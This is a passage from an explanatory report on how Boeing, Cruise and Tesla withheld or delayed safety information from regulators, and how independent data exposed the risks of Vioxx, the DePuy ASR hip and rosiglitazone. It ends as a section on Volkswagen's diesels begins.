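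The rating assumed that pilots would recognise the problem within seconds and stop it. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, found in 2019 that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator without the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off. The board later made recommendations about such assumptions and how crews respond to several alerts at once, as AVweb's *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin* notes.

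In both crashes MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of faulty readings from a single sensor, according to McGraw Hill's *U.S. Appeals Court Refuses to Reopen Boeing 737 Max Criminal Case* (2026). The flight recorder from the Indonesian Lion Air plane showed that MCAS activated more than 20 times.

### Who at the FAA needed to know

The FAA had to decide whether the 737 MAX was airworthy and how much training its pilots needed. Separate groups with different reporting lines made these decisions. The certification engineers needed to know how MCAS could fail and what would happen if it did. The Aircraft Evaluation Group, which set the training, needed to know how the flight controls differed from those of the previous model. Boeing was divided in the same way. One team supplied information for certification, and the Flight Technical Team supplied it for training.

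The Aircraft Evaluation Group graded training from Level A, the lightest, to Level E. Pilots could complete Level B in a few hours on a tablet, but Level D generally required time away from passenger flights to train in a full-flight simulator, which costs millions of dollars. One of Boeing's stated aims for the 737 MAX was that pilots of older 737s would need no more than Level B training, so that their airlines could switch cheaply. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training.

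### How MCAS disappeared from the manuals

The fullest account of what happened next is the statement of facts attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, which Boeing signed in January 2021. Boeing admitted these facts and agreed not to contradict them. Its admissions do not bind Mark Forkner, the 737 MAX's chief technical pilot, whom the statement calls "Boeing Employee-1". A jury acquitted him of related charges in 2022.

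In June 2015 Forkner and others told the Aircraft Evaluation Group, the FAA group responsible for training requirements, that MCAS could activate only in the high-speed turn. After the redesign, Boeing disclosed the wider speed range to FAA airworthiness staff but not to the training group, which provisionally chose Level B on 16 August 2016. Forkner acknowledged in an email the same day that the approval assumed "no significant systems changes to the airplane".

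On 15 November Forkner was flying a simulator when MCAS activated at low speed. He messaged a colleague that it was "running rampant" and that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague replied that it was not a lie, because nobody had told the two of them. Boeing's engineers had apparently redesigned the system without informing the team responsible for describing it to the training group. According to the agreed facts, the two pilots had passed on outdated information in good faith until the simulator session.

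Boeing admitted that the deception began at this point. An official from the training group asked Forkner about the simulator flight, and he did not mention the change. A senior engineer confirmed to him that MCAS could operate outside the high-speed turn and suggested experts who could tell him more. On 17 November the FAA sent Boeing a draft of its training report. Boeing returned it five days later and proposed deleting a reference to MCAS. Forkner's explanation was that MCAS was "outside normal operating envelope". He asked for the deletion again in January 2017.

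The training group had already agreed to leave MCAS out, but on the understanding that ordinary flights would never trigger it. Neither pilot corrected that understanding. The FAA published the report on 5 July 2017 with a Level B requirement and no mention of MCAS. Manufacturers have to include the report's information about aircraft systems in American airlines' manuals and training materials, so these left out MCAS too. Between January and July, the Flight Technical Team had also sent airlines drafts of these documents that left out MCAS.

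### Boeing employees who worked for the FAA

Official reviews found that many of the certification engineers did not know about the redesign, although the agreed facts suggest that they did. In 2020 the Department of Transportation's inspector general reported that Boeing had not submitted certification documents detailing the change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew of it, but key certification engineers said they did not. An international panel of aviation authorities had concluded in 2019 that information about MCAS reached the FAA in fragments, through poorly connected groups. The panel thought the agency would probably have examined the system more closely if its technical staff had fully understood it.

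These findings do not quite contradict the statement of facts, since flight-test staff also work on airworthiness. But they show that a firm may need to do very little before it can say it told the regulator.

One reason so few FAA engineers had studied MCAS is that the agency delegated much of the work to Boeing. Since 2005 the FAA has been able to authorise whole companies to carry out certification tasks for it. *Proposed Alternative Statement of Facts* (Ryan, Babu and colleagues, 2024), a court filing by relatives of people killed in the crashes, describes the arrangement. Boeing employees known as authorised representatives act for the FAA inside the company, and manufacturers may have authority to approve changes to their own designs. The FAA's acting head told the Senate in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion to do all this work itself. Delegation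 also gives the work to people who know the aircraft well, but Boeing pays them, and they may hesitate to report anything that would delay its aircraft.

Investigators for the House of Representatives' transportation committee found that this had probably happened. Their September 2020 report, issued by the committee's Democratic majority, describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. At least four authorised representatives knew of the test, and none told the FAA. Notes from a 2013 meeting show that Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS to outsiders as part of the existing trim system, because presenting it as new might mean more certification work and training. An authorised representative agreed with the plan. Of the representatives who responded to a 2016 company survey, 39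 per cent said they had perceived undue pressure.

Prosecutors concluded that two technical pilots carried out the deception and that senior management did not facilitate it. Ryan and colleagues allege that the conspiracy included other employees and began in May 2013, three and a half years earlier than Boeing admitted. Boeing has not admitted this. The 2013 notes make it plausible that more people at Boeing than the two pilots wanted to play down MCAS, but choosing a convenient description is not the same as concealing a later change.

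The FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group itself decided to leave MCAS out of the training report, so delegation does not explain the omission. Some FAA staff knew that MCAS worked at low speed, while others agreed to delete it from the report on the understanding that it did not. The FAA bears some responsibility for this because it had no reliable way to share such information between them. A shared list of changes to the flight controls might have been enough to fix that.

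In December 2020 Congress strengthened manufacturers' duty to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, prohibited interference with authorised representatives, and ordered a review by an expert panel. The panel reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised the representatives' management, but that the representatives could still face interference and retaliation. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million, partly for interfering with safety officials' independence, according to Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026).

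### Between the two crashes

The Aircraft Evaluation Group learned from the Lion Air crash on 29 October 2018 that MCAS could operate at low speed. On 6 November Boeing sent airlines a bulletin warning that a faulty angle-of-attack sensor could make the aircraft push its nose down. It told pilots to use the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes switching off the electric trim. The FAA made the instructions compulsory the next day. Neither Boeing's bulletin nor the FAA's directive named MCAS. Boeing described the system to airlines in a message on 10 November, and many pilots learned then that it existed.

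Later that month, Boeing executives met representatives of American Airlines' pilots, who secretly recorded the conversation. One executive said the company tried not to overload crews with unnecessary information, and doubted that knowing about MCAS would have changed the outcome. Boeing's main defence of its manuals was that pilots did not need to know why the stabiliser was moving, because the remedy was the same whatever the cause.

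The second crash counts against that reasoning, but it also makes it less certain that disclosure alone would have saved lives. The Ethiopian crew had access to the new instructions and did switch off the electric trim, but they were flying too fast to turn the stabiliser back by hand. They then restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Simulator practice might have helped them more than additional written instructions, and Boeing had misled the FAA about whether pilots needed that practice.

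Boeing misled the FAA again after the first crash. Forkner had left in July 2018, and the colleague from the 2016 exchange had succeeded him. Boeing admitted that this second pilot told the training group he had not previously known about the wider speed range. He also caused the company to give a presentation saying that Boeing and the FAA had "discussed and agreed on" removing MCAS from the report. That was true, but the presentation left out what the two pilots had known at the time.

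Boeing gave the pilots' messages to the Justice Department in February 2019, a month before the second crash, but did not give them to the FAA until October. The Justice Department therefore had this evidence while the FAA was still deciding what to do about the aircraft. The head of the FAA demanded an explanation for the delay. Prosecutors wrote that Boeing's response had "frustrated" the first six months of their own investigation, though it later cooperated and supplied all the relevant facts it knew.

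Boeing also did not promptly tell the FAA about a second fault. The 737 MAX was supposed to alert pilots when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but on most aircraft the alert did not work unless the airline had bought an optional display. Boeing's engineers discovered this in 2017, decided that it did not affect safety and planned to fix it in a later software update. Boeing told the FAA and airlines only after the Lion Air crash.

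The FAA had enough information to act before the second crash. An internal analysis in late 2018 estimated that the 737 MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if MCAS was not corrected. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing revised the software, presumably expecting the fix in time. The Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed on 10 March 2019. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days later, citing satellite tracks and evidence from the crash site. Most other countries had already grounded it. The grounding lasted 20 months and the two accidents cost Boeing more than $20 billion, according to The Citizen's *32 Kenyan families to receive $2.7 million each over 2019 Ethiopian Airlines*.

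### The acquittal of Mark Forkner

Forkner is the only person prosecutors charged over MCAS. At his trial in Fort Worth in March 2022, he faced four counts of wire fraud. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the redesign and that the company and the government were making him a scapegoat. They said his messages described trouble with the simulator. The jury deliberated for less than two hours and acquitted him on all counts.

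Forkner's acquittal is in tension with Boeing's admission that he deceived the FAA on its behalf, but does not strictly contradict it. The wire-fraud counts concerned a scheme to obtain money from airlines, whereas Boeing admitted conspiring to obstruct a government agency. A company may also admit facts to end a prosecution because a conviction would be too damaging. No court has tested the evidence against the two pilots and found that either intended to deceive, and Boeing's admissions are better evidence of its own conduct than of what Forkner was thinking.

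### The case against Boeing

In January 2021, prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States. They also signed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which they would drop the charge if Boeing met agreed conditions within three years. After a long dispute, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025) replaced that deal.

| | 2021 agreement | 2025 agreement |
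|---|---|---|
| Criminal penalty | $243.6 million | A further $243.6 million |
| Compensation for victims' families | $500 million | A further $444.5 million |
| Compensation for airlines | $1.77 billion | None |
| Required spending on compliance, safety and quality | No set amount | At least $455 million |
| Total | About $2.51 billion | About $1.14 billion |

The 2021 penalty equalled what Boeing estimated it had saved by avoiding simulator training, and was the lowest in the sentencing guidelines' range. The airlines' share included money that Boeing had already paid them for the grounding. Prosecutors did not require an independent monitor, partly because other employees had disclosed the wider speed range to FAA staff, though not to the staff Boeing had deceived.

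Families of the dead objected that prosecutors had negotiated the agreement without consulting them. In October 2022 Judge Reed O'Connor ruled that the conspiracy had directly harmed the people killed, which made them crime victims in law. Paul Cassell, the families' lawyer, argues in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that if Boeing had been honest, the FAA would have required training that would have prevented both crashes. The judge had largely accepted this argument, and later wrote that Boeing's offence might be "the deadliest corporate crime in U.S. history". But he concluded that he could not change the agreement.

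On 5 January 2024, two days before the agreement's term ended, a panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. In May prosecutors declared that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. Their reasons concerned its factories rather than MCAS. Boeing relies on its own production records when it certifies to the FAA that each aircraft is airworthy. Prosecutors found that workers had sometimes removed parts without recording it. Boeing itself disclosed that employees at a plant in South Carolina had marked steps as complete when they were not. Boeing did not admit that it had breached the agreement.

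Boeing agreed in July 2024 to plead guilty. O'Connor rejected the plea agreement that December because it limited the court's role in overseeing a proposed monitor and used diversity criteria in choosing one. Under the Trump administration, prosecutors dropped their demand for a guilty plea and signed the 2025 agreement. They argued that a jury might acquit Boeing, according to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026). Forkner's acquittal suggests the risk was real, although Boeing had already admitted the facts and agreed that prosecutors could use them at trial.

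Boeing again admitted that its conduct was a crime, but it was not convicted. It must employ a compliance consultant for two years, and prosecutors can revive the case if they decide it has broken the new terms. O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025. He said the deal did not secure enough accountability to protect the flying public, but he had no authority to refuse. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal on 31 March 2026 and declined to reconsider in May. Its ruling took effect on 18 June, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. Boeing's lawyer had told the court that the company deeply regretted the crashes and that more than 60 families supported the agreement. Lawyers for some of the families announced in August that payments from the second fund, about $1.3 million for each person killed, would begin soon.

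Boeing has also faced claims that it misled investors. In 2022 it paid $200 million to settle the Securities and Exchange Commission's allegation that, after the Lion Air crash, it assured the public that the 737 MAX was safe while knowing that MCAS posed a safety issue. Boeing neither admitted nor denied the allegation. In a separate lawsuit over alleged concealment, an appeals court overturned a ruling that had let investors sue as a group, according to Law360's *4th Circ. Overturns Class Cert. In Boeing Investor Case*.

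A lawsuit by subsidiaries of Norwegian Air may reveal more about who knew of the problems. They allege that Boeing induced them to buy the 737 MAX by overstating its safety. Law360's *Norwegian Air Affiliates Seek Boeing Exec Depo In 737 Case* reported that they have asked a judge to order a former executive to testify about what top managers were told during the aircraft's development.

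## Crash data held by carmakers: Cruise and Tesla

Investigators of the 737 MAX crashes could recover the aircraft's flight recorders. After a crash involving a partly or fully self-driving car, the manufacturer may have the best record before the police arrive. An ordinary car's event recorder stores basic data such as speed and braking. A software-driven car can also record what its sensors detected and how its software responded, and it may send much of this to the manufacturer over a mobile connection. Police can measure skid marks and interview witnesses, but they usually cannot tell whether the software detected a pedestrian.

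Crash data should be easier to share than a broken infusion pump, because the manufacturer can hand over an exact copy and keep the original. Yet Cruise, a driverless-taxi company owned mainly by General Motors, did not tell officials the most important fact in its record of a crash. Tesla said for more than a year that it did not have a crash record that was in its possession.

### The San Francisco crash

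On 2 October 2023 a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane, which hit her too. According to Cruise, the car mistook this frontal collision for a side impact. The car then pulled forward about 20 feet, dragging her.

Exponent, an engineering consultancy, later reconstructed the crash second by second. It found that the Cruise car could not have predicted the first collision, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The car's sensors detected the other car hitting the woman, and it slowed slightly a fraction of a second before hitting her. Cruise therefore had good grounds for blaming the other driver for the first impact, but its own car was responsible for the dragging.

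### Showing a video without stating the fact

Cruise staff met city, state and federal officials the next day. Cruise and General Motors later hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review Cruise's disclosures. Fortune (2024) reported the firm's finding that Cruise had intended to play the full video in each meeting with regulators. Connection problems sometimes prevented this, and Cruise sent the video in the following weeks. Its staff never said aloud that the car had dragged the woman, preferring to let the "video speak for itself".

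Some of the employees who briefed officials may not have known about the dragging beforehand. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), colleagues who knew had not told them, and they learned of it while watching the video with officials. That might excuse their silence at the start of a meeting, but not after they had seen the video.

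California's Department of Motor Vehicles alleged that the video it saw ended before the dragging and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. The law firm, however, found that Cruise had played, or tried to play, a video that included the dragging, according to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*.

This dispute would hardly have mattered if Cruise had written one sentence saying that its car had dragged a pedestrian 20 feet. An official watching a video has to see the whole clip, on a working connection, and recognise within seconds what is happening to someone underneath a car. If the official misses it, the company can still claim to have disclosed it. A written statement is easy to file and forward, and a company can face prosecution for a false one. Regulators also need the video to check the statement.

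Cruise's written reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, which the argument that the video was enough also does not explain. Reporters received an incomplete video, and Cruise did not correct the public account after its officials knew what the full video showed.

### What the authorities did to Cruise

The Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permission to operate driverless cars on 24 October 2023. The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates driverless taxi services, ordered the company to explain why it should not face a penalty. Cruise offered to settle on 5 January 2024 (Cruise, 2024), and the commission approved a penalty of $112,500 that June.

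NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million in September 2024 for its incomplete reports, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024). CarPro noted that the agency also required a plan to improve the company's crash reporting.

The criminal case followed in November. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* announced that prosecutors had charged Cruise with giving NHTSA a false record, intending to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence the investigation and agreed to pay $500,000 under a deferred prosecution agreement. Claims Journal reported that the agreement would last three years.

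That January, Quinn Emanuel had criticised Cruise's "passive, nontransparent approach" but found that the evidence so far did not establish that leaders or employees had sought to mislead regulators. This was milder than Cruise's later admission, just as the findings of Guidant's panel had been milder than that company's later guilty plea. As with Boeing, Cruise's admission does not prove what any particular employee intended, but it is better evidence about the false report than Quinn Emanuel's review, which Cruise and its owner had commissioned.

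### The missing file in the Benavides case

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot. The system controls steering and speed but requires the driver to stay attentive. He looked away to pick up a dropped phone. The car hit a parked vehicle and then two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

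The car automatically sent Tesla a "collision snapshot", a file containing sensor data from the crash, but the police had no copy. Thadani and Siddiqui reported in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that after Tesla's system confirmed receipt, the car marked its own copy for deletion, which was standard practice.

About two months later, a Florida Highway Patrol investigator took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre. A technician copied some data onto a thumb drive and told him it was corrupted. The technician later testified that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, where the snapshot was. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that the computer had transmitted data during the visit. An expert for the victims testified that switching the computer on could start software updates and put the deleted file at risk.

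Lawyers for Angulo and the Benavides family requested the crash data in May 2023. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) reports that Tesla supplied diagnostic logs and video from the forward camera but said the snapshot had never arrived. Tesla's servers normally index snapshots by the identity of the car's computer and by trip. Tesla said it had searched for both identifiers, found neither and concluded that the car had not sent the file.

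In August 2024 the lawyers obtained the computers from the police. Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot unit to see what it held, but the lawyers' technical consultant, a hacker known as greentheonly, objected that this could destroy the evidence. The two sides eventually agreed that he could work from a copy. That October he found the deleted data within minutes and confirmed that Tesla had received the snapshot moments after the crash. Tesla then acknowledged that the data had been on its servers all along.

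### Was it concealment or a failed search?

Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, called the company "clumsy" but denied any impropriety. He told the jury that Tesla would never have hidden the file, since it helped Tesla's case by showing that an attentive driver would have had time to react. The victims' lawyers believed Tesla had deliberately deceived them and the police. According to Thadani and Siddiqui, testimony from a member of the Autopilot team indicated that someone at Tesla had probably acted to delete the server copy. If so, the deletion was evidently incomplete.

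Judge Beth Bloom ruled in April 2025 that there was not enough evidence that Tesla had wilfully withheld the file or tried to destroy it. She attributed the delay to negligence and ordered Tesla to pay the costs of the delay, but refused to punish the company by deciding the case against it. That would have required strong proof of bad faith, so her ruling does not show that the accusation was false. She also noted that the lawyers now had the data, three months before the trial.

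Even an honest mistake would be troubling, because nobody outside Tesla could have repeated its search. The family obtained the file only because the police had kept the computers for five years and nothing had overwritten the data. Greentheonly says that Tesla has since tightened access and that he could not recover the data from a similar crash today.

Once both sides had the snapshot, they drew different conclusions from it. The reconstructed video showed the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away. A car travelling at 60 miles an hour would cover those distances in about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. The lawyers also claimed that separate log data would show the radar detecting the parked vehicle from more than 350 feet, or four seconds at that speed. They argued that the car should have warned McGee, while Tesla argued that he should have been looking.

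### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible for the crash and awarded about $243 million against it, including $200 million in punitive damages. The verdict was not a finding that Tesla had hidden data. Tesla (2025) pointed out in its post-trial motion that Bloom had ruled its handling of data after the crash too remote from the injuries to support punitive damages. But the jury had heard about it, which Tesla argued was unfairly prejudicial. A person familiar with the company's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute over the data had probably affected the verdict significantly.

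Bloom upheld the verdict on 20 February 2026, and Tesla appealed. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reported that Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the appeals court in July to overturn the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory award. Tesla puts its share of the compensatory damages at $42.3 million, which would make the limit about $127 million. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) also supports Tesla, arguing that the company did nothing reprehensible and that the jury held the driver primarily responsible. The appeal was still pending in August, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which has filed its own brief against the verdict.

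A judge in another Florida lawsuit over an Autopilot crash took a harsher view of Tesla's conduct. He found on 23 October 2025 that Tesla had wilfully or deliberately disregarded two orders from 2023 to produce documents (CleanTechnica, 2025). Tesla had handed over about 123,000 pages on 25 July, four days before a hearing on whether to punish it. According to Electrek, the judge called the pages "virtually useless", and Tesla's witness testified that the required documents were easy to find by clicking on hyperlinks.

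### The federal order on crash reports

Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes under a Standing General Order. The current version, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs for three years from its issue that April. As of May 2026 it applied to 106 named manufacturers and operators. It covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and Level 2 systems such as Autopilot. A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so switching off at the last moment does not exempt the company from reporting.

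| Crash on a public road | Automated driving | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital for treatment, an airbag deploys, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | 5 days | 5 days |
| None of these, but a vehicle needs towing | 5 days | No report |
| Only property damage, probably over $1,000 | 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, but the car hit another vehicle or object, or no other vehicle was involved | 15th of the next month | No report |

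The five days begin when the company receives notice of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it has not verified the claim. This is much stricter than the rule on safety defects, whose deadline starts only after a determination that a defect exists. Late, incomplete or untruthful reports can bring civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

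NHTSA publishes the reports, but companies can ask it to keep three items confidential: the version of the automated system, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and all or part of the written narrative. Without the first two, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a software update made crashes less common or whether a car was operating outside those conditions. The narrative may matter most, because if the Cruise crash happened now, the public report would have to show that a vehicle hit a pedestrian, but the dragging would probably appear only in the narrative. NHTSA would see the full text and could reject the request for confidentiality.

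The 2025 amendment made reporting easier for companies. The original order gave them one day to report serious crashes, according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA institutes ADAS crash reporting* (2021). NHTSA abolished that deadline, ended monthly filings from companies with no crashes to report, and introduced the $1,000 threshold. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* noted earlier speculation that the agency would repeal the order.

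In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into why Tesla had reported many crashes several months or more after they happened. NHTSA's reporting order required Tesla to report most of them within one or five days of receiving notice. Tesla attributed the delays to a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. That may be true, but the order defines notice so broadly that unread data on Tesla's servers could arguably have counted.

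NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a May notice, leaves the order unchanged while the agency plans to turn it into a permanent regulation. NHTSA expects about 3,700 initial reports a year on Level 2 systems and 5,400 on automated driving. These totals do not show which technology is safer, because the automated driving total includes minor crashes and neither total is adjusted for miles driven. NHTSA declined to require companies to report mileage, saying that the order exists to identify possible defects and that the agency can request mileage figures when it investigates.

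NHTSA also found that companies reporting under earlier versions of the order had sometimes misclassified Level 2 systems as automated driving, and vice versa.

Some commenters on the 2026 notice wanted independent verification of what companies report. NHTSA refused, arguing that verification would delay the reports and make them more expensive, and that the agency already consults police reports, news stories and consumer complaints. Those sources can reveal a crash that a company failed to report, but they are unlikely to show what the car's sensors detected.

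## Independent data that exposed what firms had not disclosed

Outsiders have sometimes found a product's dangers using data the manufacturer did not control, or data a lawsuit forced it to release. This usually took years, and some of their warnings proved partly wrong or are still disputed.

### Health records: Vioxx and the Sentinel system

Health insurers may have records of both a patient's prescriptions and any later heart attack. Researchers can use these records to compare drugs without asking the manufacturer for data. *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death* (Graham, Campen and colleagues, 2005) did this for Vioxx with data from Kaiser Permanente, which provides health care to more than 6 million Californians. David Graham worked for the FDA.

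The study covered 1.4 million adults who had received a prescription for Vioxx or a related painkiller between 1999 and 2001. Of these, 8,143 were hospitalized with a heart attack or died suddenly of heart disease. The researchers matched each with up to four similar people who had experienced neither, and compared which drugs the two groups were taking.

The odds of serious heart trouble were 1.59 times as high on Vioxx as on celecoxib, a rival drug. At high doses they were 3.58 times as high, but only 18 people in the comparison were taking such doses. Compared with people who had stopped taking painkillers, people on Vioxx had 1.34 times the odds, a difference just short of statistical significance (confidence interval 0.98 to 1.82). Naproxen did not appear to protect the heart, although Merck had explained the results of its own trial by saying that it did.

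These results came too late to make much difference. The data ended in December 2001, but Graham did not present early findings until August 2004. The FDA posted a preliminary version that November, after Merck had withdrawn Vioxx because of a trial the company itself had funded.

A faster search of health records might have helped, but less than one would hope. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib*, a 2026 British study, used past records to examine when the drug's cardiovascular risk became detectable. The link became statistically significant only after three years on the market, around 2002. That was two years before the drug's withdrawal, but about two years after FDA received the results of VIGOR, Merck's trial comparing it with naproxen.

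In 2007, Congress ordered the FDA to build a system for routinely searching health records. The FDA began with a pilot and launched the full system, Sentinel, in 2016. Insurers and health systems keep their own records, run a program that the FDA sends them, and return mainly summary counts. The FDA can therefore study tens of millions of patients without collecting their files.

The pilot showed that independent data can also correct a false alarm. Dabigatran, a blood thinner, went on sale in the United States in 2010, and FDA received many reports of serious bleeding. Doctors may have been more likely to report bleeding on a new drug than on warfarin, which they had prescribed for decades. In 2012 FDA announced that, in the pilot's records, new users of dabigatran did not bleed more often than new users of warfarin. A larger study of Medicare patients in 2014 had more mixed results, finding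 less bleeding in the brain on dabigatran than on warfarin but more in the stomach and bowel.

### Implant registries: the DePuy ASR hip

A joint registry records each artificial hip when surgeons implant it and again if they have to replace it. It therefore counts all the implants as well as the failures, which are hard to overlook because they involve a second operation. Australia's orthopaedic surgeons run a registry that flags an implant if its replacement rate is more than twice that of comparable implants and the difference is statistically significant.

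The ASR was a metal hip made by DePuy, part of Johnson & Johnson. One version, which resurfaced the patient's own joint, reached Australia in 2003, and the other, a conventional hip replacement, followed in 2004. According to *What is happening with hip replacement?*, the registry first published concerns about the resurfacing version in 2006, flagged it in 2007, and flagged both versions in 2008 and 2009. Mondaq's *Defective hip replacements* notes that the registry also told the Australian regulator about its concerns in 2006 and 2007, and the regulator set up an expert group. DePuy withdrew the ASR from Australia in December 2009, after surgeons there had implanted more than 5,500.

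So about half of the six-year delay came after the registry published its first warning. DePuy had attributed failures to surgeons' technique. This may have been partly right, because a metal hip's position affects how quickly it wears, and a bad design is hard to distinguish from bad surgery in registry data. But a hip that ordinary surgeons often position badly is a poor choice for their patients.

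Patients elsewhere waited longer for a recall. In May 2010 the registry for England and Wales told the British regulator that the ASR had a high replacement rate. HSA's *Recall of medical devices*, a notice from Singapore's regulator, reports that the analysis covered 216,693 hip patients, and that 2.9 per cent of the whole group needed a replacement within five years. DePuy recalled the ASR worldwide that August, citing a replacement rate of about 12 per cent for the resurfacing version, as MedCity News (2010) reported.

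That comparison probably exaggerates the problem, since surgeons tend to resurface the hips of younger, more active patients, who wear out implants sooner. *Five-year results of the ASR XL Acetabular System* made a fairer comparison with Australian data. Surgeons had replaced 9.3 per cent of conventional ASR hips within five years, against 3.4 per cent of other conventional hips. Lawsuits later revealed that in 2011, after the recall, Johnson & Johnson privately estimated that nearly 40 per cent of the ASR hips would fail within five years.

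### Compelled publication: GlaxoSmithKline and rosiglitazone

In 2004 New York's attorney general sued the drug company GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), alleging that it had concealed trials of an antidepressant in children. GSK settled without admitting wrongdoing. Medical Xpress (2010) reported that the settlement required GSK to post its trial results on a public website. The website also covered GSK's other drugs, including rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug sold as Avandia.

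For *Effect of rosiglitazone on the risk of myocardial infarction* (2007), Nissen and Wolski searched this register, FDA's website and the medical journals. Of 116 possible trials, 42 met their criteria, according to touchENDOCRINOLOGY's *The Blow Up*. No trial was big enough to settle the question alone, so they combined them in a meta-analysis. The odds of a heart attack were 1.43 times as high on rosiglitazone.

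Adding the trials together would have hidden this. There were 86 heart attacks among 15,560 patients on rosiglitazone (0.55 per cent) and 72 among 12,283 others (0.59 per cent), which makes the drug look slightly protective. But one long trial, with a large share of the heart attacks, had twice as many patients on the comparison drugs as on rosiglitazone, and this raised the comparison group's overall rate. Nissen and Wolski avoided the problem by comparing patients within each trial before combining the results, which they could do only because the register listed each trial's results separately.

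FDA already had a similar warning. Its commissioner, Andrew von Eschenbach, told Congress in June 2007 that GSK had submitted its own analysis of 42 trials in August 2006, along with a study of insurance records that found no extra risk. FDA did not discuss either publicly at the time because they conflicted, and it considered GSK's way of pooling the trials unsound. As with the Guidant defibrillators, the regulator had received the evidence but had not told patients. Nine months after GSK's submission, two outsiders used the register to raise the alarm without needing permission from GSK or FDA.

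GSK still had advance notice of the article because one of the journal's reviewers had leaked it the draft. *Rosiglitazone, marketing, and medical science* (2010) describes a congressional inquiry into the weeks between the article's submission on 2 May and its publication on 21 May. The FDA first learned of the article's methods and findings on the day of publication.

Whether the alarm was justified is less clear. The table shows how the estimates varied.

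| Analysis | Outcome | Risk on rosiglitazone relative to comparison | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSK's pooled trials, 2006 | Reduced blood supply to the heart | 1.31 | 1.01 to 1.70 |
| GSK's insurance records, 2006 | Hospital treatment for a heart attack or blocked arteries | 0.93 | 0.80 to 1.10 |
| Nissen and Wolski, 2007 | Heart attack | 1.43 | 1.03 to 1.98 |
| The same authors' update, 2010 | Heart attack | 1.28 | 1.02 to 1.63 |

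GSK rejected the 2007 article as based on "incomplete evidence" (MDedge, *Analysis Ties Rosiglitazone to Increased MI Risk*). A re-analysis that August suggested that the statistical method had inflated the risk (Cedars-Sinai, *Re-Analysis of Controversial Meta-Analysis Says Writing Off Rosiglitazone May Be Premature*, 2007). *Rosiglitazone Revisited* (Nissen and Wolski, 2010) still found more heart attacks among patients taking the drug, but no clear excess of deaths from heart disease.

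The FDA severely restricted rosiglitazone in 2010, then lifted most of the restrictions in 2013 after outside experts rechecked GSK's largest trial and found no increase in heart attacks. In 2020, a team led by Joshua Wallach used individual patient records that GSK had since shared and estimated an odds ratio for heart attack of 1.17 (confidence interval 0.92 to 1.51). The drug does increase the risk of heart failure. The concern about heart attacks arose from published summaries, which were not enough to resolve it, and the effect remains disputed.

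### Independent measurement: Volkswagen's diesels

Outsiders can sometimes test the product themselves. Engineers at West Virginia University were first approached in November 2012 about measuring the exhaust of European diesel cars on American roads (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016). The client was the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group. The university's emissions centre recalled proposing a budget of about $194,000 and receiving about $69,000 (CAFEE, 2019).

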